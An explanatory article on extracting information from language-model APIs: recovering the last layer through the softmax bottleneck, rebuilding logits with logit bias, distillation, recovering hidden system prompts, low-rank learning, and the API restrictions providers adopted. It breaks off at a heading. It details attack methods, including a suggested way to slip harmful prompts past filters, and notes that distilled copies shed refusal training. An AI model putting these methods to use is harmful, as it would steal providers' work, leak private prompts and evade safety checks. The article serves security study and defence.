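# Limiting model extraction by withholding logits and truncating outputs, and why this fails for open weights

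## What a model API returns and what can be taken through it

A large language model writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends in text, the company runs the model on it, and the API returns an answer. The customer never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that hold nearly all of the model's abilities.

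Every answer depends on those numbers, though, so every answer reveals a little about them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first attacks of this kind to Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied fairly simple models from several online prediction services. Providers of language models have since begun to return less by hiding the scores that the model computes along the way, reporting only the few highest, shortening the answers, or concealing the model's working. These limits work only if the provider runs the model and controls all of its output. They fail for a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, and equally for a leaked or stolen one.

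### How a model produces a token

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. To choose the next token, the model first converts the preceding text into a single list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list, called the hidden dimension, is between 4,096 and 8,192 in the LLaMA models. The model's last layer is a matrix, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the hidden vector gives one raw score per token, called a logit. In the smallest LLaMA, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is about 2% of the model's roughly 7 billion weights.

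A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The serving software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (or takes the most likely one, called greedy decoding), adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds and produces 50 million logits, none of which are visible to a customer who gets only text.

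With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the arithmetic fits in a small table. If the text so far is "The cat sat on the", the last layer might give the four candidate next tokens logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | −0.440 |
| sofa | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | −1.440 |
| floor | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | −2.440 |
| moon | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | −3.440 |

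The exponentials add up to 11.475, and each probability is a token's share of that total. The last column holds the logprob, the natural logarithm of the probability, which is how APIs usually report scores. Logprobs preserve the differences between logits but not their overall level. For example, "mat" is exactly 1 higher than "sofa" in both columns. Adding 3 to all four logits changes neither the probabilities nor the logprobs, so someone who has every logprob knows every logit up to one unknown constant added to them all.

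### What the customer sees

An API that returned full logits would give the customer the second column of the table, and the rest could be calculated from it with simple arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that did this. They first developed their attack for this case, then worked out how to reconstruct the full logits from the more limited output that real services returned.

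The narrower output is usually a short list of the most likely tokens with their logprobs. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give 5 and 20 as typical lengths in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*. With a list of two, the customer in the example sees "mat" at −0.440 and "sofa" at −1.440, converts these to probabilities of 0.644 and 0.237, and subtracts both from 1 to find that the tokens off the list share the remaining 0.119. The customer can't tell how they share it. A split of 0.087 and 0.032 fits, but so would an even split or giving all of it to "moon".

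Nie and colleagues distinguish between logprobs and raw logits. When the API returns only a short list of tokens, logprobs reveal more. A customer who sees only the raw logits 2 and 1 doesn't know the total that softmax divides by. They know only that each hidden token has a logit of at most 1, so the hidden tokens' combined probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.35. With logprobs, the customer can calculate that it is 0.119.

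An API can also return only the sampled token, so the customer sees just "mat". Repeating the query lets the customer estimate the probabilities, but slowly. A thousand repeats would produce "mat" about 644 times and "moon" about 32 times, which is enough to estimate the probability of "mat" to within a percentage point or two. In a real vocabulary, most tokens are far rarer than "moon", and one with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million paid queries. Under greedy decoding, repeating the query reveals nothing new because the API returns "mat" every time.

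An API's response times can also reveal information about the model, even if the provider limits logprobs. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists response times among the things an outsider can observe, and describes an audit in which researchers used timing alone to infer the general architecture of one of OpenAI's models.

All these customers have black-box access: they can send inputs and see only what the provider returns. White-box access means holding the weights, so that one can compute every hidden vector and every logit, and change the weights too. (NIST draws the line more strictly and counts an attack as white-box only if the attacker also knows such things as the training data. On that wording, a person who downloads an open model without its data is in a grey zone between the two. For present purposes the weights are enough, because anyone who has them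 can print the whole table above for any prompt.)

### Three different things called truncation

"Truncating outputs" is an awkward phrase, because people use it for cuts made in quite different places.

With top-K truncation, the provider reports scores for only the K most likely tokens at each position, but the text of the answer is unchanged and arrives in full. The example above with two logprobs is top-K truncation with K = 2. It's easy to confuse with top-K sampling, a setting that changes what the model writes by discarding all but the K most likely tokens before the model picks one. With top-2 sampling, the model would never write "moon", and "mat" would come up 73% of the time.

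Response truncation cuts off the output text at a maximum length. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens on a model that could otherwise produce up to 4,096. Because the cut depends only on length, it may remove padding or the answer.

Providers can also truncate outputs by content, by hiding the model's reasoning. Many current models write out step-by-step working before they answer, and the provider can remove that working or replace it with a summary. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes this as the usual practice of companies that sell reasoning models. In Jiang's example, the customer receives "42" as the answer to a maths problem, without the derivation.

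A provider can make these cuts separately or together. For example, a service might return long answers with no scores, or short answers with twenty logprobs per token. Whether "truncation" works therefore depends on which cut is made and what it is meant to prevent.

### Three different things called exfiltration

Terms for the attacks are also used inconsistently. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, classifies taking a model through ordinary queries as *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) use "exfiltration" for smuggling the actual weights out of a data centre, and specify that their attacker does *not* learn from the model's answers. "Model extraction" also varies in meaning. NIST uses it for obtaining information about a model's architecture and parameters, while MITRE's *Extract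 AI Model* describes training a look-alike on collected answers. More recent work such as *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes extraction of functionality from extraction of parameters or architecture.

**Parameter extraction** means computing some of a model's actual weights from its replies. It uses algebra more than imitation and relies on precise scores. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models this way, up to a linear transformation, for under $20. No set of queries can identify all the original weights, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. NIST cites a proof that even building an exact functional equivalent is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method that works in every case is known. This worst-case result doesn't rule out recovering particular layers of particular models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in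 *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. When RAND (2024), a research organisation, asked security and AI specialists how plausible such extraction was, their answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

**Capability copying** reproduces what a model can do without copying its weights. The usual method is distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often distill their own models to get small, cheap versions of large, expensive ones. An outsider can do the same by writing a large set of prompts, collecting the teacher's answers, and adjusting the student's weights until its predictions match them. For example, Jiang collected one answer to each of 10,000 prompts in mathematics, coding and general instructions,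 then trained a smaller open model on the unedited answers.

In the four-token example, a student trained on text alone learns that the teacher wrote "mat", and training raises the probability that the student gives to "mat". With the full probabilities, it also learns that "sofa" was a reasonable second choice and "moon" a poor one, and training pushes its four probabilities towards 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The student therefore learns more from each position of each answer. But it can still learn from the text alone, which is also the product that the customer is paying for.

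Researchers disagree about how good the copies are. Zhou and colleagues cite early work which found that imitators mostly picked up a model's style and rarely its knowledge or ability, and Brown and colleagues describe distilled models as typically much weaker than their teachers. Zhao and colleagues point to copies that matched or beat the original on particular benchmarks. The style-only finding no longer holds up well, at least for reasoning. Nie and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in 2025 that a student model can learn to reason from a teacher's written-out working, without its logits. A copy can therefore be worse than the original overall and still be very good at the tasks its maker wanted it for.

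**Weight theft** is taking the weight file itself, through intrusion, a leak or an insider, so the thief doesn't have to infer the weights from the model's outputs. According to RAND, the thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may well reveal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the file is easier to guard than research know-how, because it is a discrete object that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

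Output limits are much more effective against some of these threats than others. The algebra used for parameter extraction needs scores, which the provider can stop returning. For capability copying, the provider can only reduce the output available to copy, because the service has to return some text to customers. Output limits do nothing to protect a model file that someone has already stolen.

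Brown and colleagues imagine an unusual case in which an intruder controls the model's server but can't plug in a drive, and so hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to fake customer accounts. The time this takes depends on the size of the compressed weights, the number of accounts, and how much hidden data each day's answers can carry. Capping the total volume of data leaving the server would slow the intruder down, but withholding logprobs wouldn't, because the intruder already has the weights and only needs a way to get them out.

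### Why providers mind

The obvious reason to extract a model is money. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, and *CloakLM* (2026) adds that producing the weights also takes months of engineering and curated data. By contrast, Jiang describes an attacker who spends tens of dollars on a few thousand queries. This comparison somewhat overstates what the attacker gets for that money, because the student model usually starts as a capable free model that someone else paid to train. Still, a competitor who avoids most of the research costs can undercut the company that paid them, and a customer with a good enough copy no longer has to pay per query, a motive that MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* describes.

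The other reason to limit extraction is safety. A provider can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation can transfer a model's core abilities without its safety measures. In its coding example, the student model may keep most of the skill but little, if any, of the training that taught the teacher when to refuse. The copy also runs on someone else's machines. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the copy's owner can study it offline or fine-tune it for harmful purposes, without the original's access controls or usage limits.

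## How full logits give away a model's last layer

Parameter extraction works on a language model's last layer because that layer has many more outputs than inputs. In the smallest LLaMA, the layer's matrix W turns a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits, so the logits can't all vary independently. Anyone who sees enough complete lists of logits can work out the length of the hidden vector, and then most of W.

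### Why all the logits fit in a small space

The logits are the matrix W times the hidden vector **g**, whose length *h* is the hidden dimension. This product is a sum of W's *h* columns, each weighted by the corresponding entry of **g**. Every list of logits the model can produce is therefore a mixture of the same *h* columns, whatever the prompt, so all the logit vectors lie in an *h*-dimensional subspace. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck.

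A model with *h* = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens is small enough to work through by hand. Each token has one row of W, and its logit is that row multiplied by the hidden vector.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, **g** = (1, 2) | Prompt B, **g** = (3, 1) | Prompt C, **g** = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 2 |

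An attacker who sees full logits has only the twelve numbers on the right. The list for prompt C is −0.4 times the list for A plus 0.8 times the list for B. The attacker can find those two coefficients from tokens 1 and 2, then check them on the others: for token 3, −0.4 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 2, and for token 4, −0.4 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 2. Four unrelated numbers would almost never pass that check. The list for every further prompt would also be a weighted sum of the lists for A and B, so the attacker concludes that *h* is 2 without having seen W or any hidden vector.

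When there are thousands of dimensions, the attacker combines the logit vectors into one matrix and computes its singular values. These measure how much the vectors spread along each independent direction, from largest to smallest. For the three prompts above they are 6.98, 2.88 and 0, and the number of non-zero values is *h*. Real models round their numbers, so the surplus singular values are tiny instead of zero, and the attacker looks for where the values suddenly drop.

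Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden dimension is 2,048. Each new prompt added another large singular value until there were about 2,048, after which extra prompts added none. Their estimate was exact or off by one for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 dimensions instead of the published 768, and they traced the difference to the model effectively using only 757.

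Counting dimensions normally takes only the logits of any set of somewhat more than *h* tokens, rather than the whole vocabulary, so finding a model's size requires far fewer logits than finding W.

### Recovering W itself, up to an unknown matrix

The logits for prompts A and B also give the attacker W multiplied by an unknown matrix. Placed side by side as columns, they form a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (−1, 2). This matrix equals WG, where G is the unknown 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors.

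The recovered matrix preserves linear relations between the rows of W. In both matrices, row 3 is the sum of rows 1 and 2, and row 4 is their difference. The recovered matrix doesn't preserve lengths or angles. For example, the first two rows of W are at right angles to each other, but the first two recovered rows aren't.

For a real model, singular value decomposition does the same job with less rounding error. It factors the matrix of logits into three matrices, and the product of the first two is W·G for some unknown *h* × *h* matrix G. More queries can't determine G, because a model whose last layer was W·G and whose earlier layers produced G⁻¹**g** instead of **g** would give the same logits for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues proved that W can't be recovered exactly for transformers with the usual residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. They also showed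 that an attacker could in principle narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, but they had no efficient way to do it.

For the smallest LLaMA, G has about 17 million unknown entries and W has 131 million, so the attack still determines most of the layer. To test its accuracy, the researchers ran it on open models, found the G that best aligned the recovered matrix with the true one, and measured the remaining error. The typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

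### Rebuilding the logits from a few logprobs

To attack real services, Carlini and colleagues first had to rebuild the full logits. Many services offered logit bias, a setting that adds a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Customers use it to block unwanted words or keep the output in a fixed format. OpenAI let customers bias up to 300 tokens at a time, by values from −100 to 100.

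A large positive bias pushes a hidden token into the short list of tokens whose logprobs the API reports. But the bias also changes the total that the softmax divides by, so the token's reported logprob differs from its logprob without the bias. The attacker corrects for this by comparing the boosted token with an unbiased reference token that is also on the list.

Let *z* stand for the original logits and *y* for the reported logprobs. The attacker adds a bias B to token *i*, leaves the reference token R alone, and doesn't know the new softmax total S:

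y_i = z_i + B − log S

y_R = z_R − log S

Subtracting the first line from the second removes S:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

(Carlini and colleagues' text has a minus sign in front of B. The plus sign follows from the two lines above, and it agrees with the corresponding equation in the Finlayson paper discussed below.)

In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the", the API's list of two left out "moon". If the customer adds a bias of 10 to "moon", its logit rises from −1 to 9, and the API reports "moon" at −0.001 and "mat" at −7.001. The formula gives −7.001 + 0.001 + 10 = 3, which is the true gap between the logits of "mat" (2) and "moon" (−1).

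If the API reports five logprobs, one goes to the reference token and the other four can each reveal a new logit. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt, and the attacker needs more than *h* prompts. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by giving one token such a large bias that the model wrote it repeatedly, and giving four other tokens a slightly smaller bias that kept them among the five reported. Each repetition lengthened the text by one token, so it counted as a new prompt and revealed four more logits within the same query.

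They also tested how well the method held up when the API returned less.

| What the API reports | How the attacker uses logit bias | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Boost four tokens, compare with a reference | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top logprob only | Lower one token's logit by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| No logprobs | Search for the tipping point, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
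| No logprobs | The most efficient search they found | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The second row covers a very restrictive API, which reports only the top token's logprob and allows only two bias values, 0 and −1. The attacker never sees the other tokens' logprobs, but lowering one of their logits shrinks the softmax total and makes the top token slightly more likely. In the example, lowering the logit of "moon" by 1 moves the logprob of "mat" from −0.4402 to −0.4197. The attacker can calculate the probability of "moon", 0.032, from that difference. For very rare tokens, the shift is too small to distinguish from rounding error.

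The attacks in the last two rows need no scores. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already described the basic search. The attacker uses greedy decoding and raises the bias on "moon" until the answer changes from "mat" to "moon". This happens at a bias of 3, which is the gap between their logits. Hiding every logprob while keeping logit bias therefore didn't prevent the attack, but it did increase the number of queries needed about fifteenfold.

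### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack with OpenAI's permission on five models available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that they had found the right hidden dimension for all five.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
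| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the whole matrix only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they didn't publish the sizes of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. These results are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI had already deprecated the three smaller models when the paper appeared, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or raise its cost.

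The stolen layer is also a small part of a model, and its share of the weights shrinks as models grow. It makes up about 2% of the smallest LLaMA and about 0.4% of the 65-billion-parameter version, which has the same vocabulary and a hidden dimension of 8,192. Someone with this layer can recover the hidden vector from a list of logits, up to the unknown matrix G. They still can't compute the hidden vector from a prompt, which is what makes the model useful.

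Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending their attack beyond one layer. Their method relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication into a larger space. The layers before it are nonlinear, so counting dimensions no longer identifies their weights. Earlier researchers had extracted complete networks, but those were much smaller and simpler, and the attacks often relied on making tiny changes to the input to see how the output changed. A language model's input is a sequence of whole tokens, so an API customer can't make such small changes.

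The researchers therefore expected no immediate practical harm from the loss of this layer. They had shown that it was possible to extract precise weights from a commercial language model through ordinary API access. They left open whether this was more dangerous than distillation, which customers could already do.

### The same leak as a fingerprint

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently at about the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values of these outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, since designers often choose powers of two, and that several hundred corrupted outputs had inflated the count. That guess is reasonable but not compelling, because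 4,608 (nine times 512) is also a convenient size for hardware and falls inside the measured range without assuming any corrupted outputs.

They inferred from a hidden dimension of about 4,096 that the model probably had around 7 billion active parameters, like other models of that width. This estimate is much less certain than the width, because models of the same width can have different numbers of layers, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, could have many more parameters in total.

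The attack was harder in practice than the algebra suggests. OpenAI's API gave slightly different scores when the researchers repeated a query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. Mixing scores from different copies would have spoiled the calculation, so the researchers left two tokens unbiased in every query. The gap between those two tokens' logprobs stays the same whatever bias the other tokens receive, so the researchers could use it to identify which copy had answered.

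Carlini and colleagues concentrated on defences, while Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in how honest customers could use the leak. They call the subspace that contains a model's outputs its *image*, and two different models are very unlikely to share one. They tested checkpoints saved during the training of a small Pythia model, and a single full output fitted the image of the checkpoint that produced it but not the images of the checkpoints just before and after.

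A customer could use this to monitor a provider. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the image stays the same, the last layer is probably unchanged, and the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained another part of the model. If the image changes completely, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. Comparing images could also expose a company that sells an open model in breach of its licence, although the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

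Knowing the image also reduces the number of API calls needed for each further full output. In the four-token example, someone with the lists for A and B can calculate the last two logits of a new prompt from the first two. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a full output would take about 800 calls instead of 20,000. Collecting the image takes millions of calls, but one group could do it and publish the result. This helps attackers who want complete probabilities for distillation as much as it helps auditors. Finlayson and colleagues judged that the benefits outweighed the harm, partly because a rival who learns a model's hidden dimension can't use it to improve their own model.

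### Reading numerical precision from one reply

Logprobs also reveal the numerical precision a provider uses to run its model. Lower-precision formats leave larger gaps between the values they can represent. Between 16 and 32, values are 0.125 apart in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and about 0.000002 apart in FP32, a 32-bit format.

The softmax hides these steps, because converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same non-round constant from each logit. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues undo this by trying different constants. If adding one constant makes all 20 logprobs land on values that BF16 can represent, the logits were almost certainly in BF16, since 20 arbitrary numbers would hardly ever all do so by chance. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 logits, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, and Gemini 2.0 used FP32.

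This is much less information than a layer of weights. But the method needs only one API call and no logit bias, so it still works against a provider that removes logit bias and keeps its list of 20 logprobs.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

Scores can also reveal text that a provider or app developer wants to keep private. Many products place a hidden system prompt before the user's message, telling the model how to behave. This prompt affects the probability of every token that follows, including tokens the model doesn't choose. Morris and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

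Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the softmax bottleneck to extend this to many tokens. A full list of logprobs contains no more information than the hidden vector behind it, so they could replace each list with about *h* numbers and lose almost nothing. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that they would need to fetch about 4,600 logprobs per token instead of 100,277. This reduction let them use the scores for 16 to 64 tokens of the answer as input to their inverter, the model that guesses the prompt. Later tokens help because a model may not use part of its prompt until well into its reply.

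The inverter was trained on 2 million instructions and tested against open Llama models. For Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 51% of held-out prompts word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method that used logprobs. On a separate set of coding prompts, it recovered 60%, up from a previous best of 17%. It did less well on conversational requests (13%) and against the newer Llama 3 Instruct, where it recovered about a third of the held-out prompts and a fifth of the coding prompts.

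Hiding the logprobs would remove much of this advantage but wouldn't make prompts secret. The 17% result on coding prompts came from a method that used only the text of the model's answers. With the original Llama 2, which had no chat training, the best of several direct requests to repeat the prompt recovered 62% on the coding set, more than the inverter did. Nazir and colleagues attribute this to that model's tendency to repeat its context. The same requests never recovered an exact prompt from the chat version, so logprobs matter most for models trained not to repeat their instructions.

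### Beyond the last layer: low logit rank

The softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for a similar pattern in longer texts. They built a table in which each row is the beginning of a text and each column pairs a possible continuation with a candidate next token. Each cell holds that token's logit given the beginning followed by the continuation. If the table has low rank, a few rows determine all the others, just as prompts A and B determined C.

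They found this pattern, approximately, in OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Unlike the limit set by the last layer, it doesn't follow from the shape of W. An untrained version of OLMo lacked it, so it seems to emerge during training. The singular values shrink gradually, with no sharp drop to mark a true dimension, and adding more rows to the approximation keeps improving it slightly.

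Golowich and colleagues used the pattern to continue a target prompt without showing the model that prompt during generation. They first expressed the prompt's row as a weighted mixture of the rows for other prompts, which could be random strings of tokens. To generate each new token, they queried the model on those other prompts, combined the logits using the same weights, and sampled from the result. The 15-token continuations were usually coherent and reflected the target prompt. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use this method to get past filters that check prompts for harmful requests. They haven't shown this yet, because they had to query the model on the target prompt to find the weights, but they expect that another model could supply them.

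If a few rows determine the rest, an attacker might be able to learn the model's whole behaviour without knowing its weights. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, a second paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), proves that this is possible under certain conditions. The algorithm keeps a set of reference beginnings and a set of test continuations. It writes each new text as a mixture of the references, then compares the mixture's predictions with the real model's logits. Whenever they disagree, it adds the continuation that exposed the error to the test set and starts again. Each error reveals a direction that the earlier tests missed, and a model of rank *d* has only *d* independent directions, so the errors must eventually stop.

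The result is a program that produces text with nearly the same probabilities as the original. This copies the model's capabilities with a mathematical guarantee that ordinary distillation lacks. In a small demonstration, the researchers ran a simplified version of the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The copy produced readable but odd sentences such as "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

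For a large commercial model, the theorem is a long way from a practical attack. It guarantees that the number of queries grows only polynomially, but the polynomial is enormous. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is

T¹³ × d⁴ × V⁴ / ε⁴

where T is the length of the text in tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary and ε is the permitted error. For texts of only ten tokens, with a rank of 100, a vocabulary of 32,000 and an error of 0.1, that comes to about 10⁴³ queries. This is an upper limit from a proof, and a practical version might need far fewer.

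The assumption about rank is a more serious obstacle. The proof needs the error of a rank-*d* approximation to be smaller than about d^−9.5, but the researchers measured an error closer to d^−0.1 in a real model. At rank 100, ignoring constant factors, the error would have to be below about 10^−19, while the measured rate gives about 0.6. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap and don't know whether a better proof could close it.

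The algorithm also assumes that the attacker can submit any sequence and receive the full list of next-token logits. Real services return much less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a survey of OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, and those gave between 5 and 20 per token.

An attacker could estimate the missing logits by sampling at a high temperature. Temperature divides all logits by a chosen number, so raising it makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 10, "moon" would come up 21% of the time instead of 3%, and the attacker could estimate its logit from far fewer queries. If the provider doesn't allow high temperatures, the attacker has only ordinary samples of text, in which rare tokens may almost never appear. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether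 any efficient algorithm could learn a low-rank model from samples when the attacker chooses the prompts. If the attacker has only text that the model wrote and can't choose the prompts, learning the model is probably intractable in the worst case, because even a model of rank 2 can encode a puzzle that cryptographers believe is hard to solve from examples.

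## What providers removed from their APIs and what it cost users

Before publishing their attack, Carlini and colleagues disclosed it to every vulnerable provider they knew of, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The attack used only settings that customers also use for ordinary work, so most ways of blocking it take something away from those customers.

### Restricting logprobs and logit bias

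OpenAI had already made one such cut in 2023. Its API had a setting called echo, which returned the customer's prompt along with the answer. Combined with logprobs, echo also gave scores for the prompt's tokens, so a single query with a 1,000-token prompt returned about 1,000 short lists of scores. Researchers could use this to measure the probability a model assigned to a text they had written. OpenAI stopped accepting the two settings together, which left logprobs only for tokens the model writes. But customers could still use logit bias to control what it wrote. Carlini and colleagues used it to force the model to repeat one token, and again got scores for many positions from one query.

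Removing logprobs also fails to protect the last layer if logit bias remains, because an attacker can still search for each logit, using 3.7 queries per logit instead of the 0.25 needed with logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting the image of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo (the subspace that contains all its outputs) would cost about $512 with five logprobs per query. The search without logprobs would cost about $7,600 at the same price per query, which might deter a hobbyist but is unlikely to deter a rival company. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this extra expense.

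Forbidding customers to use logprobs and logit bias in the same query has almost the same effect on an attacker as removing logprobs, since the attacker can still use logit bias without them. It's easier on customers, who can still use each setting in separate queries.

Removing logit bias is much more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API that doesn't offer logit bias. Carlini and colleagues mention that other settings, such as unrestricted temperature and top-k sampling, might still leak something.

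As a compromise, a provider can replace logit bias with a block-list, which lets customers ban tokens but not promote them. Carlini and colleagues expected this to stop their attack while preserving some legitimate uses. Whether it would stop the attack depends on how many tokens a customer can ban. Suppose the API shows two logprobs for "The cat sat on the", and the customer bans "sofa". The API now shows "mat" at −0.170 and "floor" at −2.170, which reveals the gap of 2 between their logits. With no limit on the block-list, a customer could work through the whole vocabulary by banning more tokens. OpenAI's limit of 300 biased tokens would have prevented that, because 300 logits per prompt are too few to measure even the 1,024 dimensions of its small ada model.

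### What OpenAI's API returns in late 2026

According to the *Create chat completion* page of OpenAI's current API reference, customers can still request up to 20 logprobs per position and set logit biases from −100 to 100, though support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists logprobs and logit bias among the settings that the o-series reasoning models don't support. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) rules out logprobs and custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra. The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't mention logprobs.

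Support was patchy in the models between these. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tested several settings on the chat version of GPT-5. The model accepted logit bias and temperature but rejected logprobs. The search without logprobs needs the two accepted settings, but the test doesn't show whether OpenAI had other defences against it.

Developers in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that several later models returned a logprob for the chosen token but often gave a server error when they requested two or more alternatives. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, so the errors look more like a bug than a policy. The sample requests in that thread turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow.

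| Date | OpenAI models | Logprobs | Logit bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | API in general | No longer for prompt tokens | Yes | Carlini and colleagues |
| Early 2024, before the fixes | API in general | Top five | Up to 300 tokens | Carlini and colleagues |
| 2024–25 | o-series | No | No | Microsoft |
| 2025 | GPT-5 chat | No | Yes | *Temperature in GPT-5 models* |
| 2025–26 | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Yes, with errors | Not tested | *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* |
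| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No | Not mentioned | OpenAI |
| Late 2026 | API reference | Up to 20, depending on model | −100 to 100, depending on model | OpenAI |

OpenAI didn't explain in its changelog why GPT-6 Astra lacks logprobs, and security may not be the only reason. A reasoning model generates hidden text before it answers, and the probabilities it assigns to its answer depend on that text. If the hidden text settles on "mat", the model may give "mat" a probability near 100% even though it would have chosen "sofa" on another run, so the logprob is a poor guide to how reliable the answer is.

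Carlini and colleagues describe Google's changes only in general terms. Google didn't stop returning logprobs entirely, since Zhang and colleagues later used them to determine the precision of Gemini 2.0.

### Changing the model's last layer

A provider can also leave the API unchanged and disguise the model's hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding false dimensions by giving the matrix W extra columns and appending the same number of random values to the hidden vector. They made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. The extra columns point in directions that W doesn't use. Their weights are small enough to have little effect on the text, but large enough for the false singular values to look real.

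This misleads an attacker about the model's width but doesn't remove W from the outputs. The random values also change with every query, so an attacker could probably shrink them by repeating each prompt and averaging the results.

A more thorough change would replace the last layer with two layers separated by a nonlinear function, so that the logits no longer lie in a small subspace. But the hidden dimension between the two layers has to be larger than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final matrix alone would have more than 10 billion weights, which is more than the smallest LLaMA has in total.

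Finlayson and colleagues point to model designs that avoid the bottleneck, including models that output bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the list of logits is shorter than the hidden vector and can't be used to work out the vector's length. A provider would have to train a new model to use this defence.

### Noise that repeated queries can't remove

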